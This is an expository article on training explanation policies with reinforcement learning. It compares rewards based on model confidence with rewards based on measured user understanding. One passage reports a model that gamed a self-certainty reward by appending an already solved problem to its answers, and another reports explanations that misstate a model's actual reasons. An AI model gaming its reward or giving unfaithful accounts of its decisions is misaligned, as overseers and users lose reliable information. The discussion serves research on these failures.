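# Training an explanation policy by reinforcement learning, with the user's understanding as the reward

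## What an explanation policy is, and two things it can be rewarded for

An explanation policy is a rule that decides which explanation a computer system gives a user, in what form and when. The user may be a doctor looking at a model's diagnosis, a student who has just got a question wrong, or an engineer reviewing code that an AI wrote. Many such policies are fixed explanation rules, which a designer sets in advance and the system applies to every user and every case. For example, the rule may be to give a reason with every recommendation. A policy can also be learned from data through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. The learning algorithm tries different explanations, records what happens next, and shifts towards the ones that led to better results. The number that scores each result is called the reward. Training raises whatever the reward measures, so the choice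 of reward largely determines what kind of explainer it produces.

Part of the demand for such policies comes from decision support, where an AI makes recommendations to a person who decides. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), these tools typically give everyone a recommendation with an explanation, which can lead to overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and can hold back people's own skills. Demand also comes from teaching. Experts who write tutoring software can produce several hints for one question, but they often find it difficult to predict which is best for students, according to *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025). People who check AI work could also use such policies. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*,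 Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe the hope that an explanation will help the responsible person know when to trust a suggestion and when to doubt it, for instance because the explanation makes no sense.

### The parts of the problem

Suppose a bank uses a language model to accept or refuse loan applications, and a trainee has to learn to anticipate its decisions, so as to notice when one of them looks odd. With each decision the system can show explanation A, a list of the factors that counted most. It can show explanation B, a very similar application that would have gone the other way. Or it can show nothing. Afterwards the trainee predicts the model's decisions on a set of new applications. The model accepted half of them, so guessing gets about 50% right. (The bank and all its numbers are invented.)

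*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the standard terms for such a problem in the context of apps that send people prompts, and the definitions apply to explanations with little change. The state is the information the system has when it chooses. At the bank, this covers the user (the trainee's last test score, say) and the case (the application and the model's decision on it). The action is the explanation shown, and showing none is also an action. Similarly, the paper's toothbrushing app decides twice a day whether to send a message. The reward is a number observed after the action, such as the seconds of brushing that follow the app's decision or the trainee's test result at the bank. The policy is the mapping from state to action. "If the last score was below 60%, show B" and "always show A" are both policies.

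*Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describes explaining in terms of states, actions and a reward. The users were crowd workers looking at an image classifier that told apart two similar Japanese characters. The state held each user's satisfaction with the previous explanation and how well the user could predict the classifier's output on four kinds of image, two that it got right and two that it got wrong. The eight actions combined two explanation methods with four sets of images. The reward was the user's total score in predicting the classifier's output on twelve images. The policies were written by hand and picked the explanation for whichever kind of image the user had predicted worst. Describing the problem this way specifies a policy's inputs, its outputs and how to score it, but the policy doesn't have to be learned.

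### One step ahead or many, online or offline

An explanation can help now, or it can help later by making the next explanation easier to follow. In the general formulation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the aim is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count:

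total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The bank could also use a third explanation, C, a short glossary of lending terms. With the first application, B raises the trainee's test score by 20 points and C by only 10. The explanation of the second application then raises the score by 25 points if the trainee started with C, but by only 5 if the trainee started with B. Over the two applications, starting with B is worth 20 + 5γ and starting with C is worth 10 + 25γ. B is therefore the better start at γ = 0 (20 against 10), C is better at γ = 1 (35 against 25), and the two are equal at γ = 0.5.

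A contextual bandit works as if γ were 0. It picks the action with the best expected reward in the present state and ignores how that action affects later cases. Full reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so it has to learn how each explanation changes the user. A plain multi-armed bandit is simpler than either and ignores the state as well. Schmucker and colleagues used one to find which form of help worked best for each practice question, on average across all students.

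It is not obvious which of these a designer should choose. Schmucker and colleagues found in their tutoring data that the help that most improved students' next try at the current question was not always the best for their performance on later questions, which is a reason to take later rewards into account. Buçinca and colleagues chose full reinforcement learning for decision support because help from an AI changes how people behave afterwards, and because some rewards, such as what a person has learned, are available only occasionally. Yeung and colleagues included a discount factor γ in their general formula but set it to 0 in their experiments, which simplified the problem to the immediate reward.

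Designers also choose where the data come from. An online algorithm learns while in use. It shows an explanation, observes the reward, updates its estimates and chooses again. The toothbrushing app works this way, updating once a week. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records and tries nothing new on anyone. Buçinca and colleagues preferred it because designers can inspect the policy before anyone depends on it, and because experimenting on people in the middle of real decisions is risky and costly. But the policy can learn only from what the records contain. If every trainee with a low score has received A, the records don't show how B would have worked for them. Buçinca and colleagues therefore collected their data with an exploratory policy, which assigned the types of assistance at random. Trella and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for online algorithms that keeps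 the probability of every action away from zero and one.

### A confidence reward and a comprehension reward

The reward for an explanation policy could be either of two kinds. A program can compute a confidence reward from the model's certainty about its answer or its explanation. This reward is available with every output, without a test or a delay. A comprehension reward is computed from what the user can do or predict after the explanation. There are several ways to measure this, but the bank's test is enough for now.

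Suppose the bank's model writes its explanation before its decision, as many language models do, so the probability it gives the decision depends partly on what it has just written. After listing the main factors (A), the model gives its decision a probability of 95%. After describing a similar application that would have received the opposite decision (B), it gives the same decision a probability of only 70%. Trainees who read A improve from 50% to 55% on the test, and those who read B improve from 50% to 70%.

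| Explanation | Model's confidence | Test score before | Test score after | Confidence reward | Comprehension reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main factors | 95% | 50% | 55% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B: contrasting case | 70% | 50% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A policy trained on the confidence reward shows A, while one trained on the comprehension reward shows B. The trainees learned four times as much from B as from A.

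The numbers could of course have come out the other way. The more basic difficulty is that the model's certainty carries no information about what a reader took in, and this is visible in the formula for one widely used measure, self-certainty. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, average, over the n tokens of an output, how far these probabilities are from an even spread:

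self-certainty = (1/n) × the sum over all tokens i of KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the model's distribution for token i, U is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The right-hand side depends only on the question, the text and the model's parameters, so its value is fixed before anyone reads the explanation. It is the same for a trainee who studies the explanation, a trainee who skips it and a manager who already knew everything in it.

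The two quantities may still be correlated across many explanations, for example if muddled text tends to lower both. But only a test of readers could establish this, and anyone who has the results of such a test can use them directly as the reward.

A user's confidence is also easy to mistake for understanding. In the human study of AI-assisted decisions in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Their confidence was about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 to 5.7 otherwise, a small but statistically clear difference. Neither seeing an explanation nor which one they saw had a detectable effect on their confidence. In another human study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37% of the cases right without help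 and did better when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy further, although participants' confidence had risen. A policy that favoured high-certainty outputs could plausibly make users more confident without making them better at the task.

### Training language models on their own certainty

The confidence reward is best known from work on reasoning, where models are trained mainly to solve problems rather than explain them. In maths and programming, the reward usually comes from comparing the output with a known answer or running it against tests, which someone has to supply. Zhao and colleagues wanted a reward that needs neither, partly to prepare for future models whose work people will find difficult to evaluate. In their method, Intuitor, the model writes seven solutions to each problem. The algorithm computes the self-certainty of each, subtracts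 the group's average, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average solutions more likely. Intuitor is an existing method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with self-certainty replacing correctness as the reward.

Trained with this signal, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained with correct answers. On a programming test it improved from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct maths answers gave no improvement. Zhao and colleagues also say that the signal promotes more interpretable explanations. Their evidence comes from the model's outputs and benchmark scores, and includes no measure of what a human reader understood.

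They found one failure themselves. When a frozen copy of the original model computed the certainty, around the hundredth update the model being trained learned to append an already solved problem to its answers. This raised the reward while accuracy collapsed. Updating that copy along with the model prevented this in their runs.

Later studies, which all used models and no human readers, were less encouraging. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried three certainty rewards on maths. Models that had only been pre-trained generally improved for about twenty updates and then declined, some to below where they started, although one maths-specialised model kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little.

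He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, offer an account of why this happens: rewards of this kind sharpen whatever the model already prefers. Their clearest case is a reward for agreeing with the model's own most frequent answer. If an answer has probability p, the best response to the reward moves it to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% goes to 80% and then to 92%. (Real training moves only part of the way at each step.) Whether the answer is right does not enter the calculation. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, training changed the correctness of its preferred answer in only three. In the other 22 it became surer of what it had said at the start, right or wrong. In their longer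 runs on a large set of problems, accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising, even with the most stable settings they could find. Small training sets were safer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the difference by the parameters that problems share. Any change that pushes all answers the same way collects reward from every problem at once, and with enough problems it can grow until the model gives one answer to everything.

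In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Intuitor, trained a small reasoning model on programming problems with four different certainty rewards. Within a hundred updates, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between roughly 700 and 1,050, while training on real test results left it at about 5,300. The model became more certain of both correct and incorrect programs, so its certainty became a worse guide to which were correct. Zhao and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, wrote longer solutions, and its certainty separated right from wrong more sharply. The studies used different starting models and tasks, and it is hard to say which difference matters most. The shortening is still the result most directly relevant to explanations, because a reward that can cut most of the reasoning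 out of a response is a poor candidate for training a model to explain.

### Confidence as an input

The other common use of confidence is in hand-written display rules. Bansal and colleagues tested one with people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. Their adaptive explanations always gave reasons for the AI's preferred answer, and added reasons for its second choice when its confidence was low. For the reviews, the threshold was the median confidence, about 89%, so half of the 50 reviews in each set fell on each side.

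The AI's errors were mostly in cases where its confidence was low. In each set of reviews, seven of its eight errors were among the 25 low-confidence cases. As intended, the rule led people to agree with the AI less often when it was unsure. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks than when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because people who doubted the AI in low-confidence cases still had to find the right answer themselves, and in high-confidence cases they had to catch its rare errors.

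This rule treats the AI's confidence as part of the state. Like the length of the review, confidence is a fact about the case that the rule uses to choose an explanation, not to score it. Buçinca and colleagues make the same separation in a policy that learns. Their state includes the AI's uncertainty and an estimate of what the user knows, while the reward is the accuracy of the decision or the user's later performance without AI help. The bank's policy might likewise learn to show the list of factors when the model is 95% sure of a decision and the contrasting case when it is 60% sure, if that raises the trainees' scores.

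The confidence figure still has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, and often it is not without further work. Bansal and colleagues found that their classifier's raw scores were poorly calibrated and corrected them before use. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning makes language models overconfident, while supervised training on example answers tends to leave them calibrated and can correct the overconfidence if done afterwards. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to pick out the answer that a teenager had written, and for five of them, stated confidence was no use in telling whether they were right. This was a single narrow task, but it is a reason to check the figure before building a policy on it.

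A bad confidence figure does much less harm in the state than in the reward. If the bank's model reports 95% on everything, a policy trained on test scores will learn to rely on the rest of the state, because the figure predicts nothing. But if the figure is the reward, training has no other standard that could reveal the error.

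## Choosing how to measure understanding

To train on a comprehension reward, a designer has to turn "the user understood" into a number. The quickest way is to ask people whether they understood, which takes seconds. The slowest is to test them again weeks later, without help. Different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

### Understanding the subject and understanding the model

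A designer first has to decide what the user should understand. A trainee at the bank could learn about the subject, such as which applicants are likely to repay a loan, or about the model, such as which applications it will accept. Tests of these two kinds of knowledge can use the same applications and yes-or-no format, and differ only in the answer key.

The two are easy to confuse because their answer keys mostly agree. Suppose the bank knows the outcomes of 100 old applications, and the model decided 85 of them correctly. An experienced loan officer who could tell exactly who would repay would match the model's decision in 85 cases without knowing anything about the model. A trainee who could predict the model perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 85% at judging who repays. Only the 15 mistakes distinguish the two kinds of knowledge, and those are also the cases where overreliance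 costs the bank money. A test of either kind should therefore include plenty of cases that the model gets wrong.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness (it reflects what actually produced the output), plausibility (it seems coherent and understandable to people) and utility, or usefulness (it helps users do what they are trying to do). Suppose the bank's model refuses an application because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation gives low income as the reason. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It may still be useful if most applicants from that postcode have low incomes, because a trainee who looks for low incomes will predict many of the model's refusals correctly. A complete printout of the model's parameters would be faithful, but few people could follow it or use it. A comprehension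 reward measures usefulness for one task, and user ratings are closer to measuring plausibility. Neither measures faithfulness, which needs separate evidence.

### Asking the user

Self-rated understanding or satisfaction is usually scored as the average of people's ratings of statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ratings are quick to collect after every explanation, and they help a designer find out whether explanations annoy or confuse people, who may then stop using the system. But a user can give a high rating without having learned anything.

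*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which students' ratings of their own learning favored one teaching method and their test scores favored the other. The researchers randomly assigned 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to two groups for two class meetings. In the first, on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked on the same problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. In the second, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a twelve-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

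After the group work, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A learning algorithm choosing between the two methods would have picked the lecture if rewarded for high ratings, and the group work if rewarded for high test scores. Deslauriers and colleagues think the smooth lectures misled students. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the group work disjointed by comparison. Students who knew more physics beforehand were somewhat better at judging what they had learned, which suggests ratings are least reliable among beginners, who usually need explanations most.

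Other teaching studies have found mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a gap in the same direction, with 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity feeling they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The study compared existing classes, so other differences between them may have contributed. But in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They already had degrees and a year of medical school behind them, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. A designer therefore can't correct ratings by assuming that the error is always in the same direction.

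### Accuracy while the AI is helping

In decision support, the obvious measure is whether people decide well with the AI in front of them:

assisted accuracy = correct decisions made with the AI's help ÷ all decisions

The accuracy of the user's decisions with the AI's help takes little extra work to measure wherever the right answer eventually becomes known, and it is the right target if the AI will always be available. But it has a serious flaw as a measure of understanding, because a user who copies every recommendation from an AI that is right 85% of the time scores 85% and may understand neither the subject nor the model. It helps to record separately how often users follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Good explanations should raise the first figure, lower the second, or both.

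*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowd workers. (This is the study of AI-assisted decisions in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.) Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two evidence documents they could open. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research.

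| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used the AI when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

People rated both kinds of explanation as clearly more helpful than the bare restatement, but the differences in how the three groups used the AI were too small to distinguish from chance. The groups made good decisions, meaning they used correct advice or held back from incorrect advice, about 68%, 70% and 69% of the time.

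The explanations did change how people worked. In the group without them, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% and 55% in the groups that had them. An explanation that saves people some reading without making their decisions worse is useful, but assisted accuracy doesn't measure that benefit. Perhaps the explanations made so little difference to decisions because everyone had access to the evidence. Nearly all the participants without an explanation said they had used the evidence to assess the claims.

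### Predicting the model

Forward simulation is a test of whether the user understands the model. The user sees an input and predicts the output. The score is the proportion of correct predictions, and the usual way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to subtract the score without it:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

The test needs inputs that the user has not seen explained, because most explanations reveal the output. The user's answers are marked against what the model does, so the test doesn't require correct answers about the world. This makes it easy to mark, although it takes more of the user's time than a rating. Yeung and colleagues used a test of this kind as their reward.

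*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used forward simulation to show how little people had understood. The participants, most of whom had no practical experience of AI, played private lenders on an invented lending platform, where a model estimated each borrower's risk of default. The explanation coloured each fact about a borrower by how far it had raised or lowered the estimate. The 107 online participants first studied 16 loan requests with only the model's estimates, and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7. After exploring the explanations, they rated it at 4.75.

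They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions. For six, they picked which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall in, and for two, they picked which of three requests the model would rate highest or lowest. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings hardly changed during these tasks, but when they saw their results the average fell to 3.64, which was lower than before they had seen any explanation. Another 40 people did a similar study under supervision and got 2.85 right on average. Most of their loss of confidence came earlier, when they had to put the model's behaviour into words.

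Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use the knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that a rating taken straight after an explanation will be too high. It is weaker evidence about whether the explanations helped, because nobody took the prediction test without seeing them first.

### Predicting the model on altered inputs

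A user can do well at forward simulation by learning a rough pattern, such as that the model refuses most people with a bad credit record. Counterfactual simulatability is a more specific test, in which the user sees an input, the model's output and perhaps an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For instance, if the bank's model refuses an applicant who has missed two payments, the user might have to predict whether it would still refuse if the applicant had missed none. To do this, the user needs some idea of which facts the decision depended on.

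*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. In the first, the predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and the altered input. In the second, it also sees the explanation. The score is again the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test on both people and language models. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For the human part, they took 50 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-4 and altered each question in seven ways. One way was to replace a key term, which turned "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. The 28 participants had to predict the model's answer, regardless of their own beliefs, first without the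 explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy was about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the gain in confidence may have come from looking at the question a second time, since the explanation always came second. Even so, a policy rewarded for users' confidence would have earned a large reward for these explanations, while one rewarded for correct predictions would have earned almost none.

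The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. They had difficulty when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police work dangerous.

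The language models that took the same kind of test gained far more, about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger, averaged over explanations from three models. Hong and Roth also report how often these models guessed at all, so part of the gain may reflect fewer refusals to answer. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is a reason for caution about replacing human users with simulated ones.

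The result also depends on how the researcher alters the inputs. In Hong and Roth's human test, adding background facts to the question gave a gain of six points, while alterations written by GPT-3.5 gave a loss of two. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to choose alterations badly. Changing one fact at a time doesn't test whether the explanation conveys how facts combine. Random edits can produce cases that would never occur, such as medically impossible patients. If the new case is too remote from the original, the test measures general knowledge. For example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. That explanation doesn't help someone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include what the model believes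 about dollar bills.

To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues used real records, for example of patients with possible heart disease, and paired each with another real record that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as predictors. Explanations by 18 models of their own answers raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Since there is less room for improvement when accuracy is already high, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

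normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

By this measure, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. The same calculation for Hong and Roth's human participants gives about 5% (0.020 ÷ 0.386), though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. Despite this average improvement, between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

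Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They have a good argument that the explanations contain some self-knowledge: explanations by other models that had given the same answer were less helpful, even when those models were stronger. Hong and Roth are more cautious, because an explanation can improve predictions even if it is a justification after the fact. The postcode example suggests that both have a point. An explanation that cites low income carries information about the model's decisions, but it will lead to wrong predictions for wealthy applicants from that postcode. So a high score is evidence about cases like those in the test, and a designer who needs faithfulness has to include cases where the stated reason and its likely rivals predict different decisions.

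A simulatability score depends on who does the predicting as well as on the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. It used five language models of different strengths as predictors. The trained explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific statements that were often wrong. The readers in the test should therefore resemble the intended users.

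### Testing without help, and counting the gain

When the aim is for people to learn the subject, the basic measure is an unassisted post-test. Users answer questions of the same kind as those explained, with the AI switched off so that they can't copy its answers. The test takes users' time, and someone has to write pre-test and post-test questions that are equally hard.

The raw rise from pre-test to post-test is the simplest score. Studies of teaching often use the normalised learning gain instead, which has the same form as Mayne and colleagues' measure:

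normalised learning gain = (post − pre) ÷ (1 − pre)

A user whose score rises from 0.25 to 0.625 has a normalized gain of 0.5, because they have learned half of what was missing (0.375 out of a possible 0.75). The physicist Richard Hake introduced the measure to compare courses whose students started at different levels (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016, *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*). He called gains below 0.3 low and gains above 0.7 high.

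The formula gives the same raw change very different values depending on the user's pre-test score. The last column of this table shows a variant, the normalised change, which divides a fall by the pre-test score, since a score can't fall by more than that.

| User | Before | After | Raw change | Normalised gain | Normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, improving | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
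| Advanced, improving | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Beginner, getting worse | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.75 |
| Advanced, getting worse | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Near-perfect, getting worse | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | −3.00 | −0.16 |

A rise in an advanced user's score counts four times as much as the same rise in a beginner's. This is fair only if the last few points are harder to learn. Nissen and colleagues compared the normalised gain with Cohen's d, which divides the rise by the spread of the scores, using results from 4,551 students in 89 courses. They concluded that the normalised gain is biased in favour of groups with high pre-test scores. Earlier researchers had disagreed about the direction of the bias.

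This bias can change which explanation a policy gives users. Suppose the bank has to choose one explanation for everyone, and half the trainees are beginners who score 0.20 on the pre-test and half are advanced trainees who score 0.80. A slow walk-through would raise the beginners' scores by 0.20 and the advanced trainees' by 0.05. A set of borderline cases would raise both groups' scores by 0.10. The walk-through produces the higher average raw gain (0.125 against 0.10), but the borderline cases produce the higher average normalised gain (0.31 against 0.25). If the policy could see each trainee's pre-test score and choose separately, the two measures would agree, because dividing all of one person's results by the same number doesn't change which explanation is best for that person.

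Falls in score are a worse problem, because the normalised gain can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. For someone with a perfect pre-test, it also requires dividing by zero. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) leaves such students out. Researchers who study whole courses can also reduce the problem by the way they average. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) describes two methods: calculate one gain from the class's average scores, or calculate a gain for each student and average those. According to Nissen and colleagues, the two nearly always agree to within 5%. But a learning algorithm normally receives a separate reward for each user, so it is in effect using the second method. If one user slips from 0.95 to 0.80, perhaps through carelessness, the normalised gain is −3, which cancels out four advanced users with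 normalised gains of 0.75 each.

A designer can avoid these problems by rewarding the raw rise in score, or the normalised change, which stays between −1 and +1. Another option is to reward the post-test score alone. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) explains that if people are randomly assigned to different treatments, prior knowledge should be about equal across the groups on average, so differences in post-test scores reflect differences in learning. The designer can still include the pre-test score, if there is one, in the state.

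### New problems and later dates

A post-test on familiar questions can't distinguish a user who has grasped a principle from one who has memorised how to answer such questions. Near transfer is the score on new problems that require the same principle in a different form. For example, a user who has practised on car loans might have to predict the model's decisions on home-repair loans.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a tutoring experiment with human learners in which the result depended on the type of post-test question. One group had a language-model tutor that responded to errors with guiding questions. The other groups received only the correct answer, with or without an explanation. On new questions about what they had practised, the tutored group scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the other groups, a modest difference that was barely statistically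 significant (p = 0.048). On a harder challenge question, the tutored group did not score detectably differently from the others. Explaining the correct answer did not help more than just stating it.

The experiment also shows why a comparison group is useful. One question retested an objective from the pre-test that the tutoring session had not covered. Scores on it went from 15% to 64%, a normalised gain of 0.58, and they did so in every group. Researchers who had tested only one kind of tutor would probably have credited that tutor with the rise.

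Delayed retention is the score on an unassisted test after days, weeks or months. To express it as a share of what was learned, one can use

share retained = (delayed score − pre-test score) ÷ (immediate post-test score − pre-test score)

If the user who rose from 0.25 to 0.625 scores 0.475 a month later, the share of the gain retained is 0.225 ÷ 0.375, or 60%. Of the measures, retention is the closest to what people usually mean by learning. But it is slow to measure, some users never come back for the test, and those who do may have learned from other sources in the meantime. A learning algorithm also has to divide one late score among all the explanations that came before it. Researchers rarely collect retention data. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed research on language-model tutors and found much less evidence of human learning gains than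 of good teaching style. Transfer and delayed retention were among the areas with the least evidence.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

The best test is usually the one closest to what users will have to do after the explanations end. If that test is too slow or expensive to serve as the training reward, a designer can train on a faster or cheaper measure, then check the finished policy with the better test on a smaller group.

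| Purpose | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether people will put up with the explanations | Ratings | Don't treat them as evidence of learning |
| Better decisions with the AI always present | Assisted accuracy | Score cases where the AI is right and wrong separately |
| Anticipate the model's outputs, for instance to notice odd ones | Forward simulation on new cases | Subtract the score without explanations |
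| Know what would change an output, for instance to advise a refused applicant | Counterfactual simulation | Use realistic alterations, and people like the intended users |
| Do the task without the AI | Unassisted post-test, checked with near transfer | Keep a comparison group, and be careful with normalised gains |
| Keep a skill for months or years | Delayed retention | Train on an immediate test if the delay is too long |

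The bank wants its trainees to notice when a model decision looks odd, so forward simulation on new applications is a reasonable training reward. But a trainee who predicts the model's mistakes perfectly might come to see them as normal, so the bank would also need to test, at least occasionally, whether trainees can tell which of the model's decisions are wrong.

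## Collecting the reward from people

The bank's prediction test produces a comprehension reward only after a trainee has studied explanations and then answered questions without them. A designer therefore has to collect enough test results from people and work out which explanations produced them.

### Why this reward is hard to get

The reward often comes late. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ordering practice problems in a Python course for high-school students in Taipei. The course lasted about five months, and the main outcome was one written exam at the end, taken without devices.

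The reward is also rare, because tests take up users' time. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a tutoring system decided how to help university students with each of 12 statistics problems. Students took one exam before the problems and one after, which gave a single measure of what each student had gained from all 12 decisions.

The reward is also noisy. A trainee who would get 65% right in the long run will often score anywhere from 54% to 76% on a 20-question test, purely through luck with the questions, so one test result is not enough to detect the effect of an explanation that adds five points.

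Testing people also changes them. Answering questions is practice, so scores can rise between two tests even if nobody explains anything in between. People also get tired and start guessing, and they learn from colleagues and from the job. Some drop out. Of the 1,047 students who joined the Python course, 770 remained in the analysis after Chung and colleagues excluded dropouts, suspected cheats and students whose programme wasn't comparable. People may skip even a short rating. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) asked psychotherapy students two quick questions after each practice session and got answers for 91 of 171 sessions.

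### A workable procedure

At the bank, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Give every trainee the same unassisted pre-test, for example 20 predictions of the model's decisions, with a few attention checks mixed in (such as a question that tells the reader which answer to pick).
2. For each application that follows, choose at random between explanation A, explanation B and no explanation, and record the probability of each choice. This is the exploratory policy.
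3. Give everyone an unassisted post-test on new applications, after the same delay.
4. Credit the results to the explanations, using a rule chosen before anyone looks at the data.

Random assignment deals with most of the problems above. Practice from the tests, learning on the job and tiredness affect all groups about equally, so they cancel out in comparisons between groups. Buçinca and colleagues collected records from 142 people under random assignment. Schmucker and colleagues used a system that chose help at random more than 23.8 million times. The system showed the help automatically after a wrong answer, because students who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

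Dropout is harder to deal with. Schmucker and colleagues used only sessions in which the student had answered at least five questions, to avoid data from people who gave up early. But if a confusing explanation makes people give up, this filter removes the evidence against it. A designer should therefore compare dropout between groups, as Chung and colleagues did, finding no significant difference. The attention checks come before the explanations for the same reason. If they came after, trainees bored by explanation A might fail them, and excluding those trainees would make A look better than it is.

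### Crediting one result to several explanations

Suppose a trainee sees B for a car loan, then A for a home-repair loan, then B for a business loan. The tests have ten questions on each kind of loan. Between the pre-test and the post-test, the trainee gains five correct answers on car loans, one on home repairs and none on business loans. Working out how much each explanation contributed to the gain of six is called credit assignment.

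| Rule | Credit to B (car) | Credit to A (home repair) | Credit to B (business) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the last explanation | 0 | 0 | 6 | Earlier explanations did nothing |
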